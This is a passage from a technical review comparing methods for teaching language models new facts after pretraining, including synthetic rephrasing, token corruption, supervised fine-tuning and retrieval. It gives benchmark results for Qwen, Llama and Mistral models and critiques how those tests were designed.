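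This is strong evidence that a language model can learn new facts well after its first pretraining, but the method used a lot of text, about 600,000 tokens for each passage. With so much text about a few sentences, the model had probably seen most of what anyone could ask about them, and plain question-and-answer text did nearly as well, at 89.6%. The passages also came from Wikipedia, so Qwen may have read them in pretraining and stored some facts in a form it couldn't easily retrieve.

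Connecting facts across documents is a harder test of whether a model can use them. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 15 million tokens of SPA text raised its score from 60.9% to 86.6% on questions that require information from more than one article in a collection of 609. The high starting score suggests that the model could answer or guess many of the questions without having learned the articles.

### Variety without new text

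If repetition of identical text is part of the problem, even artificial variation might help. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, tested this by replacing random tokens in the input with other tokens, choosing different ones in every pass. In one version, the sentence "Michael Chen continues to lead product development" reaches the model as "Michael ensures continues to lead product development". The model still has to predict the original words:

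$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid \tilde{s}_{<t})$$

This is the ordinary pretraining loss, averaged over random corruptions of the preceding text $\tilde{s}_{<t}$, with the targets $s_t$ left unchanged. The model can't rely on one exact sequence of words to predict the next word, because it rarely sees the same sequence twice.

Pulivarthi and colleagues continued pretraining Mistral 7B Instruct, using LoRA, on two technical manuals, descriptions of 24 invented companies and Wikipedia text about little-known subjects. Average accuracy was 13.8% before training, 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training with random replacements.

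Corrupting the original text gave 26.8% accuracy on the invented companies, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text and 24.5% for ordinary training on five times as much EntiGraph text. Corruption doesn't require a second model to write text, but it replaces only a modest amount of rewriting, far less than the 350-fold expansion that Yang and colleagues used. Combining corruption with paraphrases gave the best results, but the model still got most of its answers wrong.

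### Questions and answers made from documents

EntiGraph, SPA and KItCAT all use continued pretraining, not supervised fine-tuning. Their results are evidence that a model can gain knowledge after its initial pretraining, but they don't show that training on prompts and answers would work equally well.

These results do make it unlikely that the name of the stage matters most. Continued pretraining on the original text alone made Llama 3 8B worse on QuALITY and helped Mistral only a little, so this method also works poorly on sparse, repetitive data. SPA's comparison with question-and-answer text suggests that such text can teach facts too, though less efficiently than a mixture of formats.

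In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning more directly. They made question-and-answer pairs from two document collections, trained models on most of the pairs and tested the models on the rest without giving them the documents. One problem with this approach is that a model learns only the facts that the training questions cover.

Their alternative first trains the model on the documents themselves, presented as answers to prompts. A prompt might give the start of a document for the model to continue, or a summary from which it must reconstruct the full text. The loss covers only the answer, so this is still supervised fine-tuning, although the content resembles that of continued pretraining. The researchers then train the model on the questions and merge its weights with the original model's to recover general abilities it has lost.

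With Qwen3-4B on one collection, this method scored 50.5%, compared with 42.4% after training on the questions alone. Part of the difference came from the amount of training. When Kou and colleagues repeated the questions until question-only training used the same number of tokens, accuracy on that collection rose by 4 to 5 points in the two models they tested. This is more than half of the original gap, but the documents still gave Qwen3-4B an advantage. Across both collections and four model families, the method improved on ordinary question-only training by an average of 3.6 points.

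These scores are generous because they count partially correct answers. Even so, Qwen3-4B got about half of the questions wrong after training on both the documents and more than 14,000 questions about them.

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model how to use facts it learned another way. *RING* (2026) first trains a model on the documents, then fine-tunes it on examples in which it writes out the relevant passage from memory before answering. The fine-tuning data also includes mathematics and programming examples without such a passage, so the model learns when it doesn't need to recall one. The news-event experiment used a similar format, with the event before the answer.

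### Training compared with retrieval

Several of these studies also supplied the documents at test time. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from tests without documents, and "both" means the trained model also had the relevant text in its prompt.

| Test and model | Training | Before | After training | Documents supplied instead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step news questions, Llama 3 8B trained to reason | Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 55% | 71% | 71% |
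| QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | Continued pretraining (EntiGraph) | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | Continued pretraining (SPA) | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% | not given |
| 2024 events, Llama 2 7B | Continued pretraining (original text) | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | not given |
| 2024 events, Llama 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 27.8% | 83.2% | 67.2% | not given |

The last two rows come from *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built EntiGraph. They made more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia descriptions of events in 2024, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. This is the only comparison in the table where training clearly beat retrieval.

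However, the test favored supervised fine-tuning in several ways. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many test questions probably concerned facts from the training questions. The fine-tuned model also had thousands of practice questions and a special output layer for choosing among the options, while the model with retrieval had only three solved examples in its prompt. In the news-event experiment, practice in answering multi-step questions raised the score from 34 to 71 even when the event was in the prompt.

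Yang, Song and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on science questions from an existing benchmark, whose facts were not new. It raised Llama 2 7B's score from 35–38% to about 80% in every subject. A large part of the gain on the 2024 events may therefore have come from learning to take the test. To check this, they would have had to fine-tune a model on questions about other events, then test it on the 2024 questions with and without retrieval.

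The EntiGraph comparison is fairer to retrieval, because the researchers tuned the search system carefully, and it found the right article for 99.6% of the questions. Training produced a gain about 80% as large as retrieval's, and combining the two added another 2 points. But retrieval needs no training, and developers can update it by changing the documents. Kou and colleagues study training for cases where searching would be too slow, raise privacy problems or be impossible.
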